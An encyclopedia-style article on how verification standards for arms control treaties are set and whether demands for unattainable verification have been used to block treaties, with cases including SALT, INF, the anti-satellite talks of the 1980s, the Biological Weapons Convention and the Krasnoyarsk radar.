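# Unattainable verification standards as a tactic for defeating arms control treaties

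## What treaty verification is and how its standard is set

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons, or to stop an activity such as nuclear testing. No world police force enforces these treaties, so each state wants its own way to check whether the others are cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union argued from 1946 onwards about how reliable those checks had to be, and Americans have argued about it just as bitterly among themselves. Supporters of arms control have long accused opponents of trying to defeat treaties they dislike for other reasons by demanding a degree of proof that no treaty could provide. Opponents reply that strict standards are sensible when the other party has a record of cheating.

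### Monitoring, verification and judgment

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification means judging from that information whether the state is keeping to its agreement. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, places that judgment at the political level.

States do most monitoring from a distance, using their own satellites, radars, seismometers and listening posts, which treaties call *national technical means*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty because they supply basic military intelligence. A treaty can add a promise not to interfere with the systems or hide things from them, which the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged in 1972.

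On-site inspection, by contrast, exists only where a treaty allows it. It includes visits by foreign inspectors and, in practice, permanent posts outside factory gates and sensors at agreed places. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, was the first to establish a large inspection program on both countries' own soil.

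This equipment detects heat, light, radio signals and vibrations, and people must judge whether these are evidence of a violation. Allan Krass's *Verification*, part of a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how they do so. Technicians process the data and analysts interpret it. Someone then decides whether the event looks like a breach, officials weigh how much the breach matters, and the government chooses a response, which may be to do nothing. Judgment plays a larger part at each step. Krass observes that people can usually agree on what the evidence shows but have far more trouble agreeing on what it means.

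His example comes from SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers. It barred both sides from changing the throw-weight of an existing missile (roughly, the payload it can lift) by more than 5 percent. He writes that the available methods may well be able to establish a change of that size with only about 50 percent confidence. A president deciding whether to accuse the other side on such a finding would have to consider how much a slightly bigger missile matters, what else that side has been doing, and how much harm a wrong accusation would do, and better satellites would not settle those questions.

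The same inspection result can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a treaty allows 100 mobile launchers, spread among 1,000 shelters, and each side may inspect 50 shelters chosen at random. Inspectors will find about five launchers if the other state is complying and about six if it is hiding 20 extra. An observer who sees five or six learns very little and will probably go on believing what he believed before.

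### Certain, adequate, effective

Three standards have competed in the American debate, and the wording of each matters.

The strictest standard is certain detection of every violation, however small. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper that argues for strict provisions, traces American demands for it to President Truman's 1950 call for "foolproof" measures. One senator took the standard further in the Senate hearings on SALT II. He told Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs. Brown would feel if her husband came home and said he had been adequately faithful. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, another chapter of Krass's book, pairs this exchange with a remark by the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The remark is true by definition, so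 no evidence can count for or against it.

Certain detection faces a logical problem before any technical one. Evidence can prove that a state has cheated, but a search that finds nothing cannot prove that it hasn't, because the result would be the same if the state had hidden its cheating very well. Ifft recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large and the inspectors had unlimited access.

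In the 1970s, the American standard was "adequate" verification. In July 1969, before the first strategic arms talks, Nixon told his negotiator Gerard Smith, in *Letter From President Nixon to the Director*, that he would limit American forces only if the United States could detect Soviet cheating "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He accepted that he might not get 100 percent assurance, but the margin of uncertainty had to be reasonable, and he would decide what was reasonable. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, the standard came to be that a treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or that affected the strategic balance, in time for an effective response. Congress wrote "adequate" into law in 1977. The House had wanted "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

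The Reagan administration then revived the term "effective" for a tougher standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, administration officials argued that the United States should detect even minor violations, because the Soviet Union might break treaty provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and ignoring this would hurt the United States politically. Eugene Rostow, the administration's first arms control director, added that treaty provisions should "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". Dewey takes "effective" here to mean, above all, an emphasis on on-site inspection.

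But the administration defined the standard differently when it had its own treaty to defend. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, explained "effective verification" to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee during its work on the INF Treaty in 1988, and the committee reprinted his words in *Senate Executive Report 111-6* in 2010. He said that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect this in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Apart from that last clause, this is the 1970s formula, and the administration's definition no longer included minor violations.

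The change of word had some substance. The INF Treaty came with far more inspection than any agreement signed in the 1970s, so the administration had raised its demands about methods, but it had not promised to catch every violation.

### What counts as significant, and in time for what

Both official standards rest on the idea of a *militarily significant violation*, meaning cheating large enough to change the military balance or threaten the other side's security. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, testified on the INF Treaty that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). A few weeks earlier, Nitze had conceded that no verification regime could guarantee that no missile was hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union. But he argued that the Soviets would trust hidden missiles less every year because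 they could not flight-test them (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*).

Brown had put the general argument to the Senate in 1979 as a "double bind". Cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter militarily and hardly worth the political risk, while the United States would detect any cheating big enough to matter in time to react. The argument is a good one for large, slow, visible things like missile forces. It is weaker where a small violation could do great harm, and it leaves open who decides what "matters".

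It is hard to decide how much undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate. SIPRI describes a proposal to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Its designers would have called the ban adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. By the designers' own figures, that was enough material for at least 1,000 bombs, though one percent a year seems negligible next to the arsenals of the time. Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

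How strict a standard someone sets for verification also depends on their beliefs about nuclear strategy. Someone who thinks a country needs only a secure ability to retaliate can tolerate a few hundred hidden warheads, while someone who thinks even a small lead gives political leverage will sincerely demand stricter verification.

Detecting a violation "in time" is useful only to a government that will act on the warning. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s believed that Washington would lack the forces or the will to respond even after it had caught the Soviets cheating. If they were right, the treaties were a bad bargain. That may be a sound reason to oppose a treaty, but better monitoring would not resolve it.

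### The arithmetic of imperfect detection

SIPRI contrasts two ways of judging how likely detection must be under a ban on nuclear tests. Someone on the monitoring side may want 90 percent assurance of catching a secret test, while someone who considers the potential cheat's position may think a 30 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter him.

The 30 percent chance of detection applies to a single test, but a violator often needs several, which raises the chance of being caught. If each violation has an independent chance *p* of detection, the probability of catching at least one of *n* violations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.3 and five violations, this is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent.

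| Number of violations | Caught at least once, if each has a 10% chance of detection | Caught at least once, if each has a 30% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 7 | 52% | 92% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

The chance of detecting cheating rises quickly with the number of tests but never reaches 100 percent, so it cannot satisfy a demand for certainty. Even very poor monitoring is more likely than not to expose a program that needs seven tests.

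The same reasoning works within one weapons program. In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University pointed out that after the initial research, a new missile has to go through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of detecting each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. They thought the real chance of detection at each stage was much better than even, and that a major program took at least ten years, which leaves plenty of time to react.

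The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of being detected, and critics of the treaties could fairly question that. A state that finds a working method of concealment will presumably use it again, so five tests hidden the same way are closer to one chance of detection than to five. The formula also offers no reassurance when a single violation is enough to do the damage. It shows that modest monitoring can deter a state that has to cheat repeatedly, but not that modest monitoring is always enough.

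### The price of a more sensitive alarm

Monitors can be made more sensitive, but they then produce more false alarms, which are harmless events that look like violations. SIPRI calls the trade-off between thorough coverage and a tolerable number of false alarms "unavoidable".

Suppose a seismic network records 1,000 harmless events a year, mostly small earthquakes and mine blasts, while one state carries out one secret nuclear test a year. At a cautious setting, the network detects 30 percent of tests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events, so over ten years it finds three tests and raises 100 false alarms. At a more sensitive setting, it detects 90 percent of tests and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless events, so it finds nine tests and raises 500 false alarms. These invented figures illustrate a real trade-off. The more sensitive setting catches three times as much cheating,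 but each alarm is less believable, because under 2 percent are real, compared with almost 3 percent at the cautious setting.

Analysts can clear up many false alarms with other evidence, and on-site inspection can clear up more. But those that reach the political level do harm even after they are explained, because a public that already expects cheating tends to remember the accusation better than the explanation. Advocates of the stricter reading of "effective" verification wanted to catch small violations and also to have fewer ambiguous incidents. Finer monitoring helps catch small violations, but on its own it also produces more ambiguous incidents.

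### Thirty-four votes

An American president can sign a treaty but cannot ratify it without the Senate's advice and consent. The U.S. Senate's *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010), which approved a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, opens with the required threshold, "two-thirds of the Senators present concurring therein". If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 opponents can defeat it. New START passed by 71 to 26. Almost three-quarters of those voting supported it, but that was just six votes more than the 65 it needed.

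The 34 senators needed to block a treaty can have different reasons for voting "no". Some may distrust the monitoring, some may want to build the weapons in question, and some may want to deny the president a success. Because every "no" counts the same, it is hard to say afterwards why a treaty failed, as with the Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Opponents with fewer than 34 votes can still try to pass amendments, which need only a simple majority. During the INF debate, the treaty's supporters worried about "killer" amendments that would force both governments to renegotiate.

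### What the blocking charge asserts

Officials who wanted treaties and those who distrusted them have mostly agreed that perfect verification does not exist. Nixon conceded this in advance and Nitze under questioning, and Dewey concedes that even on-site inspection has "serious limitations". The dispute is about people who ask for perfect verification anyway, or for a lower standard that is still unattainable. SIPRI writes that concern about verification may be "a convenient device for prolonging negotiations and preventing agreement".

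Put precisely, the charge makes three claims about the person demanding proof:

1. The standard is unattainable. No measure that is available, or that the parties could negotiate, would meet it.
2. The person knows this.
3. The person's real objection to the treaty is something else.

All three have to be true. A senator who overestimates what satellites can do may set an impossible standard by mistake. Another may know that nobody can find every hidden warhead and conclude that the United States should never sign a treaty limiting warheads. That position may be unwise, but it is not dishonest. And a senator who opposes a treaty for unrelated reasons may still be correct that it cannot be verified.

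The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Engineers and seismologists can do much to settle the first, but "could negotiate" is a political matter, and the other side is not always the obstacle. During the talks on the 1991 START treaty, the American Joint Staff preferred to leave sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty to avoid verification of American forces. The second claim depends on what experts had told the person, and when. The third is the hardest to establish, since people rarely write down that their stated reason is a pretext. The best evidence is probably what they do when the other side accepts their demand. If they then support the treaty, the demand was real, but if they make a new one, the first may have been a pretext, unless they have since learned something that justifies asking for more.

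## The case that impossible demands are used to block treaties

Allan Krass, who wrote of verification as a possible "convenient device" in his book for SIPRI, made the charge more carefully than most. He warned that anyone who read only the official record of forty years of American–Soviet talks would conclude that verification had been the main obstacle to agreement, a conclusion he called "highly misleading". He wrote that it had never been clear how far the concerns about cheating came from "a genuine desire for enforceable and lasting agreements" and how far they were a way to avoid limits that a government did not want. He did not estimate how much each motive contributed, and he added that most arms control proposals do raise real verification problems.

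He wrote more bluntly in the book's last chapter, SIPRI's *Conclusion*, that after superpower relations soured in the late 1970s, verification became "a convenient whipping boy" for people who really wanted to challenge arms control itself. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) went further in an article on nuclear testing, also called *The politics of verification*, accusing opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring.

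### How the tactic would work

An official who wants to keep a weapon that a popular treaty would ban can avoid defending the weapon by arguing that the other side could cheat. He can then still present himself as a supporter of arms control who is waiting for a better treaty. The treaty's supporters can't dismiss the objection, because they also want a treaty that the other side will keep.

Few outsiders can check what a president tells them about verification. Governments keep secret most of the evidence about what their satellites and sensors can detect, which in Krass's view had left the public with "little more than leaks and guesswork". Even the Senate had no authoritative source of its own to check an administration's account against. This secrecy can also help a president who wants a treaty and overstates how well he can monitor it. But leaks reduced that advantage, because, as Krass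 noted, current and former intelligence officials kept a group of senators well supplied with material on alleged Soviet violations.

An official who wants to block a treaty doesn't need to say anything false. Monitoring data have margins of error, sometimes large ones, and he can choose the pessimistic end of the range just as a supporter can choose the optimistic end. But his task is easier, because the supporter has to show that the United States would catch any cheating that mattered, while the official only has to describe one plausible way of cheating that it might miss. If the supporter answers that scenario, the official can look for another, as an honest skeptic might too.

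An opponent of a treaty does not need to persuade a majority of the Senate, since 34 senators can defeat it. Senators also influence a treaty well before the vote. Krass wrote that the American negotiators had the concerns of one senator, Henry Jackson, constantly in mind throughout the strategic arms talks of the 1970s. An official inside the administration may not need any senators, because if he can persuade the president that no verifiable agreement is possible, there will be no negotiation and no treaty to vote on.

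### Judges with an interest in the verdict

The people who assess whether a treaty is verifiable often work for agencies that the treaty would restrict. Krass's clearest example is the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading scientists and administrators there, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, argued against a ban on nuclear tests and encouraged their laboratories to find ways to evade one. When President Carter took up the idea of a ban in the late 1970s, laboratory administrators helped change his mind.

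The weapons laboratories had a direct stake in whether testing was banned. An Energy Department official responsible for the weapons program said it needed more underground tests and about 15 percent more research and development staff. In the same period, several groups of seismologists assessed whether they could monitor a ban, and the most cautious assessment came from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. One Livermore scientist argued against a ban to a scientific audience without mentioning verification. He thought the United States needed to keep testing for military and technical reasons, which would have applied however good the monitoring was.

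This is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove bad faith. Krass himself pointed out that people can read uncertain data to their own advantage without being dishonest. He also credited a Livermore physicist with helping negotiate the unusually detailed verification rules in a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions.

Giving the job to a civilian agency would not remove the problem. The CIA has no weapons programs to protect, so it may well judge the evidence with less bias than the armed services. But it also builds and operates intelligence systems. Krass quoted an analysis warning that intelligence agencies may be tempted to favor treaty terms that make it easier for them to collect intelligence, whether or not those terms serve the treaty.

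### The ban on anti-satellite weapons

Krass's main example of a verification claim that might be a cover was the Reagan administration's position on anti-satellite weapons.

The Soviet Union began testing an anti-satellite weapon in 1968. A large rocket put an interceptor into orbit, where it maneuvered to within a few kilometers of its target and exploded into shrapnel. By 1983, the United States was preparing to test its own, a small missile that an F-15 fighter would fire from high altitude.

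The two governments had held three rounds of talks on limits in 1978 and 1979, but these lapsed as relations worsened. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, a history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Soviet Union then submitted draft treaties to the United Nations in 1981 and 1983. The 1981 draft covered only weapons stationed in orbit and would have let both countries keep the systems they had. The 1983 draft would have banned testing and required both countries to destroy their existing anti-satellite systems. The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either. Congress responded by restricting American tests and withholding money for the missile until the president reported on his policy.

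On March 31, 1984, Reagan told Congress in a letter, now in the Reagan Library, that his administration had found no further agreement that would serve the overall interest of the United States and its allies. He named three obstacles: "significant difficulties of verification", the diverse sources of threats to satellites, and the danger from Soviet satellites that could find targets for Soviet forces.

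The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 1984) had drafted a fuller explanation for the House Foreign Affairs Committee that February. Its director, Kenneth Adelman, wrote that the United States depended on a small number of satellites, so even small-scale cheating could do disproportionate harm. If he was right, the usual reassurance that cheating too small to see is too small to matter did not hold in this case. The Soviet interceptor was relatively small, and it rode on a rocket that the Soviets also used for other launches. Nobody in Washington knew how many interceptors existed. The Soviets could easily hide some for use in a crisis, and they would still know how to build more even if they destroyed every one.

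Adelman also raised a problem of definition, because the nuclear-armed missiles that defended Moscow could hit satellites passing overhead, whatever a treaty called them. He said the United States wanted its own anti-satellite weapon, both to deter Soviet attacks and to be able to stop an enemy from using satellites that supported its forces.

Critics thought the last reason was the important one. Krass quoted a July 1984 *Los Angeles Times* analysis in which Strauss and Wollack predicted that the officials who opposed an agreement would use verification as their public argument, although "in fact many of these officials oppose the very concept". This is his most direct evidence of motive, and it is fairly thin, because it is two writers' account of what officials believed and the passage he quoted includes no official saying so.

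### What the technical studies found

Krass's other evidence was technical and came from John Pike, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' *Space Weapons Race* (1983). Pike asked whether a treaty would need to ban testing anti-satellite weapons, deploying them ready for use, or possessing them at all. He considered how well each side could check compliance with each ban using its own satellites, radars and other equipment.

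| What the treaty forbids | Soviet interceptor | American missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Deployment | Verifiable | Very difficult once testing is complete |
| Possession | Not verifiable | Not verifiable |

The Soviet weapon was easy to watch because of its rocket, which was about 150 feet long and more than 10 feet across. American early-warning satellites could see it launch, radars could track the interceptor in orbit, and its approach to a target looked unlike the movements of other satellites. Only a few launch pads were ready for it, and American analysts could identify them partly by how promptly the Soviets cleared them of snow.

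Pike agreed with the administration that a ban on possessing interceptors couldn't be fully verified. He wrote that the Soviets could hide a handful even if the whole staff of the CIA and the FBI, helped by the Post Office, could roam the Soviet Union at will. But he didn't think this mattered much, since an interceptor was harmless without a rocket and a launch pad. Even if the Soviets used all eight suitable pads, he estimated, they could shoot down only about one satellite a day and would need several weeks to destroy the 18 American satellites then in low orbit. He considered the administration's standard "so strict, that one wonders as to its seriousness".

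The American missile was harder to monitor. It was about 18 feet long, the planned force was only 112, and ground crews could fit an ordinary F-15 to carry it in about six hours. Once the United States had finished testing it, the Soviets would have had little hope of verifying a ban on its deployment. The administration was therefore citing verification as an obstacle while developing a weapon that would make verification harder.

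The Federation lobbied for a ban, so its report was not neutral. The physicist Garwin was not neutral either, and held in *Space weapons* that "an effective ban is feasible and can be negotiated quickly". The Office of Technology Assessment had less of a stake and reached a more mixed conclusion. In *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control*, Karas, Callaham and colleagues (1985) judged a complete ban the hardest option to verify. The Soviets could keep their interceptors, and perhaps build more, without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. A narrower treaty could ban testing, along with the deployment of weapons in space. If Americans would rely only on the parts of a treaty they could check, the complete ban would protect them no more than the narrower one.

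The experts disagreed less than the slogans suggest. Krass, citing Pike, wrote that analysts had made a strong case that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be "highly verifiable". Pike had made that case for testing and for deployment of the Soviet weapon, but he had conceded that nobody could verify that the interceptors had been destroyed, which was the administration's stated objection. In his closing chapter, Krass was more exact and called only a ban on testing "eminently verifiable".

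### Did the administration set an impossible standard?

Adelman said that the United States could not verify that the Soviets had destroyed every interceptor, so the administration knew the standard was unattainable. But the requirement followed from existing proposals. The Soviet draft of 1983 called for both sides to destroy their existing systems, and the Senate voted that year to make American tests conditional on a good-faith effort to negotiate a comprehensive ban. Anyone assessing those proposals had to ask how the United States would know that the interceptors were gone.

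The critics' better complaint is that the administration didn't offer a narrower measure. Reagan announced in 1982, and repeated in his letter, a policy of considering verifiable measures that would "ban or otherwise limit testing and deployment of specific weapons systems", and a test ban fitted that description.

In June 1984, the Soviet Union proposed talks on space weapons, with both sides suspending tests and deployment from the day the talks opened. Three months earlier, Reagan had told Congress that formal negotiations would not be productive, but his administration now said it was ready to discuss limits. It also wanted to discuss nuclear missiles, and it refused the moratorium. The Soviets objected to both positions and declared the talks impossible. Pike had already judged a halt to testing verifiable, and the congressional analysts later identified it as easier to check than a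 complete ban, so something other than verification must have weighed heavily in the administration's refusal.

One likely reason was that the Soviets had already tested their weapon 20 times, while the United States had not yet fired its new missile at a target in space. In *Violating SALT*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Hackett complained that stopping the American tests would lock the country into "a position of inferiority". That was a substantial objection. Karas and colleagues agreed that a test ban would do less about the existing Soviet weapon than about future ones. But the Soviet weapon was not very impressive. By Pike's count, the newest version, which homed in on heat, had failed all six of its tests.

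Missile defense was probably another reason. In March 1983 Reagan had launched his program to defend the country against nuclear missiles, and its technology overlapped heavily with that of anti-satellite weapons. Karas and colleagues concluded that any anti-satellite limitation or test ban would almost certainly impede the program. Reagan's letter of March 1984 did not list this among the three obstacles, although a longer report accompanied the letter. Supporters of the program outside the government were more open about their priorities. In *Space Weapons, The Key to Assured Survival*, another Heritage paper, Foelber (1984) cited the Soviet record on treaty compliance as a reason to oppose a ban, but thought it "perhaps more important" that a ban would stop the United States from deploying defensive weapons in space.

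In *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program*, Reagan (1987) later stated his position more plainly, telling Congress that he was "personally committed to developing an operational U.S. ASAT" and asking it not to reimpose a moratorium on testing. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing such weapons against targets in space. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification*, one can argue that a norm against these tests lasted more than two decades, until China conducted one in 2007. That restraint fits Pike's view that countries can see each other's tests, but it can't show whether the Soviets would have kept a treaty that also required them to destroy their interceptors.

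### Motive and merit

A hidden motive would not have made the administration's objection false. Even if Adelman cared only about getting the American missile built, the Soviets could still have hidden interceptors, and Pike agreed that they could, though he wanted a ban. Pike's support for a ban likewise has no bearing on whether he was right about the length of the Soviet rocket.

An official can sincerely oppose a treaty on several grounds, even when each would be enough on its own. Reagan gave three reasons, and Adelman openly wrote that the United States wanted to be able to attack hostile satellites. Perfect verification would not have met that objection. If anything, it would have strengthened it, because a ban that both sides fully kept would have protected the Soviet satellites Adelman wanted to threaten.

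A treaty opponent misleads people if he implies that better verification would win his support when he knows it wouldn't. Supporters may then spend years improving the monitoring without gaining his vote. Krass thought most of these disputes were really about military doctrine, with verification as a "surrogate", and that the two sides would do better to argue about doctrine directly. In the anti-satellite case, that would have meant asking whether the United States gained more from being able to destroy Soviet satellites than from making its own safer.

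Motive matters more when the audience can't check the argument. Anyone could look for a mistake in Pike's reasoning about rockets and launch pads. But Reagan sent Congress a classified report along with the public one, and most Americans couldn't read it. They could only decide how far to trust the people who wrote it, so it was relevant that the Defense Department, which was developing the American missile, co-chaired the group that studied whether to ban it.

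## The case that strict demands are sincere, and the view that both sides use verification politically

Many people demanded strict verification because they thought a treaty with a secretive and hostile government would restrain only their own side, a concern unrelated to protecting any particular weapon. They expected their side to discover the other's cheating too late or do too little about it. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the classic version of this argument in 1961, before the superpowers had agreed to any limit on their nuclear arsenals.

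### Iklé's question

Iklé's article "After Detection—What?" is almost entirely about the proposed ban on nuclear tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes it at length. Iklé thought the debate about how to detect violations had skipped the question of what a government considering cheating expects to happen if it gets caught. If it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", even a very high chance of detection won't stop it. He had worked through the possible reactions the year before in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

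Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions might worry a cautious violator but not an adventurous one. The injured country might also drop them, because punishing a past breach would get in the way of policies it cared about more. That left military responses. The injured country could restore the old balance by resuming whatever it had given up, or go further and build more than it would have built without the treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view of restoration as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and thought it a poor deterrent.

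Simple arithmetic lies behind that remark. Suppose cheating is worth *G* to the violator if nobody notices, and the chance of detection is *p*. If the other side only restores the old balance, a violator who gets caught is no worse off than before, so cheating has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 100 percent. If the response also imposes a penalty *C* on the violator, cheating is no longer worthwhile once *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. The penalty therefore has to be just over a ninth of the gain if the chance of detection is 90 percent, and more than twice the gain if it is 30 percent.

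A person can therefore sincerely demand an unattainable standard. Someone who believes that Washington will never do more than restore the balance after a violation will find that no realistic monitoring removes the incentive to cheat, and may conclude that only certain detection is good enough. But a government that has prepared a response that would leave the cheater worse off can manage with fairly mediocre monitoring.

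Iklé recommended preparing the response, which he called "a program to deter evasion". The program would require a country to show in advance that it would pay more for defense and accept a faster arms race. He doubted that the United States and its allies would manage this, partly because he expected the people most afraid of nuclear war to oppose any military reaction. Roberts points out that opponents of arms control often treat Iklé's title as a rhetorical question, although he meant it as a real one.

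The later record gives his pessimism some support. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) studied four cases of cheating for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favors strict standards. By 1927, Britain and France were tired of enforcing Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. Within a few years of the 1991 Gulf War, several members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume normal, profitable relations with Iraq. The United States moved from threatening North Korea to offering it inducements. Pressure ended the violation peacefully in only one of the four cases, which involved a Soviet radar.

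The authors admit that their sample is skewed, because they chose only agreements that somebody broke. Their study therefore leaves out any treaty that a state kept because it feared the response. They answer that nearly all agreements have been violated at some point, which is probably true, but many of those violations were presumably much smaller than Iraq's.

### Open and closed societies

Iklé's argument could apply to any two rivals, but American conservatives added that the Soviet Union and the United States were different in kind. Dewey wrote that Moscow could check on the United States by following the press and congressional hearings, and that open, adversarial politics would force Washington to comply anyway. The United States had no such help in judging Soviet behavior. In *Wellen and Ford*, a published exchange on verification, the conservative position starts from the assumption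 that "we will ourselves comply" with a treaty, so "we need to be bloody sure he will". The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) still makes this argument, describing a century of agreements in which American idealism about the other parties produced results "predictably disadvantageous for the United States".

The claim about information is the stronger part of this argument. Dewey noted that the Soviets did not publish figures for their weapons, and only accepted or rejected Western estimates. He imagined that the United States believed they had 440 launchers for the SS-20, a mobile missile, when they had 800. A 50 percent cut that Americans expected to leave 220 would, he wrote, leave 400. Moscow could keep even more, 580, if it destroyed only the 220 launchers that the treaty appeared to require. A complete ban reduces the problem, as Dewey recognized, because any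 launcher found afterwards is a violation, whatever the original total was.

Secrecy can also make an innocent state look guilty. Chayes (2006) notes that the American government was embarrassed after identifying trucks in satellite images of Iraq as mobile weapons laboratories. Other countries have good reason to demand more access to a closed society, but also to doubt their own suspicions about it.

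The claim that democracies comply is weaker, and one of the cases in Koch and colleagues counts against it. The Weimar Republic was a democracy, yet it evaded the disarmament clauses of Versailles because its politicians either sympathized with the army or were too weak to stop it. Koch and colleagues still conclude that authoritarian governments cheat more, but they also find that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept. Weimar fits the second finding better than the first, since Versailles was imposed on it.

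### Small violations as evidence of intent

Supporters of SALT said minor cheating wouldn't matter militarily. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) replied that small infractions revealed how the Soviets regarded the whole agreement, and that a series of them might together change the balance. Someone who reasons this way can sincerely care about a violation that gains the other side almost nothing.

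The Heritage study's examples come from the first SALT agreement of 1972, and in several of them American monitoring worked well. In 1973, the United States spotted about 150 new Soviet silos. The Soviets said they were launch control centers, and the United States accepted this explanation in 1977. The study called it implausible that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles, since they would know the United States would notice. It still warned that they could convert the silos later.

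Another complaint concerned the SS-19 missile, which had a volume of about 100 cubic meters. The United States had announced that it would treat any missile much over 70 cubic meters as "heavy," but the Soviets had refused to agree to a definition and had agreed only to limit any increase in the size of their silos to 10–15 percent. Even that limit was unclear, because adding 15 percent to both the depth and the diameter of a silo increases its volume by 52 percent. American intelligence had measured the missiles and the silos, but stricter verification could not have corrected the problem because the text did not forbid what intelligence found.

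### The secret biological weapons program

The strongest evidence for the strict view comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty signed in 1972 with almost no verification. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. Members review it every five years, and a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

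The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons program ever known, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in institutes that looked civilian. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. According to Chayes, the events stayed a mystery until the political climate improved and information became easier to get. A scientist from the program defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

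The Soviet program is a serious problem for the "double bind" that Harold Brown described to the Senate, in which cheating is either too small to matter or too big to hide, because it was neither. It also closely fits the claim about open and closed societies, since the United States had given up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union expanded its own. After the program was discovered, the United States, Britain and Russia set up a joint process to bring Russia into compliance, but Roberts reported in 2001 that doubts remained.

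But the program is poor evidence about missile treaties. The same biology laboratory can do permitted defensive work and prohibited offensive work, and the two can look alike from outside. A missile force needs silos, submarines or launchers, and engineers have to flight-test the missiles.

It also doesn't prove that the convention was a bad bargain. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, so the United States gave up very little by signing. Roberts writes that Washington saw little or no value in being able to retaliate in kind, and that it would not respond to Russian cheating by rebuilding its own arsenal. Without the convention, the Soviets could have built the same weapons legally. The treaty may have done harm by making Western governments less watchful, but that is hard to measure. A treaty with better verification was not obviously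 available either, because Moscow still refused to admit outside inspectors.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union committed its other famous violation in plain view of American satellites. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defense against missiles. Such a defense needs very large radars, which take five to seven years to build and can't be hidden. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors.

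In July 1983, American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Koch and colleagues describe a site more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, with the radar facing northeast across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was about 270 feet tall and 500 feet long. Analysts estimated that work had begun in 1981 or 1982. The United States had not thought to look there, and Dewey put the delay in finding it at about 18 months.

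The Soviets said the radar was for tracking satellites, although it pointed toward the horizon rather than up at the sky. American agencies agreed that it broke the treaty but disagreed about its purpose. The CIA concluded in 1986 that it closed the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network, while Defense Department officials suspected that it was meant to direct a national missile defense. Former Soviet officials later said that they had first chosen a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but that building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. They knew that Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty, but they expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat the violation as a technicality.

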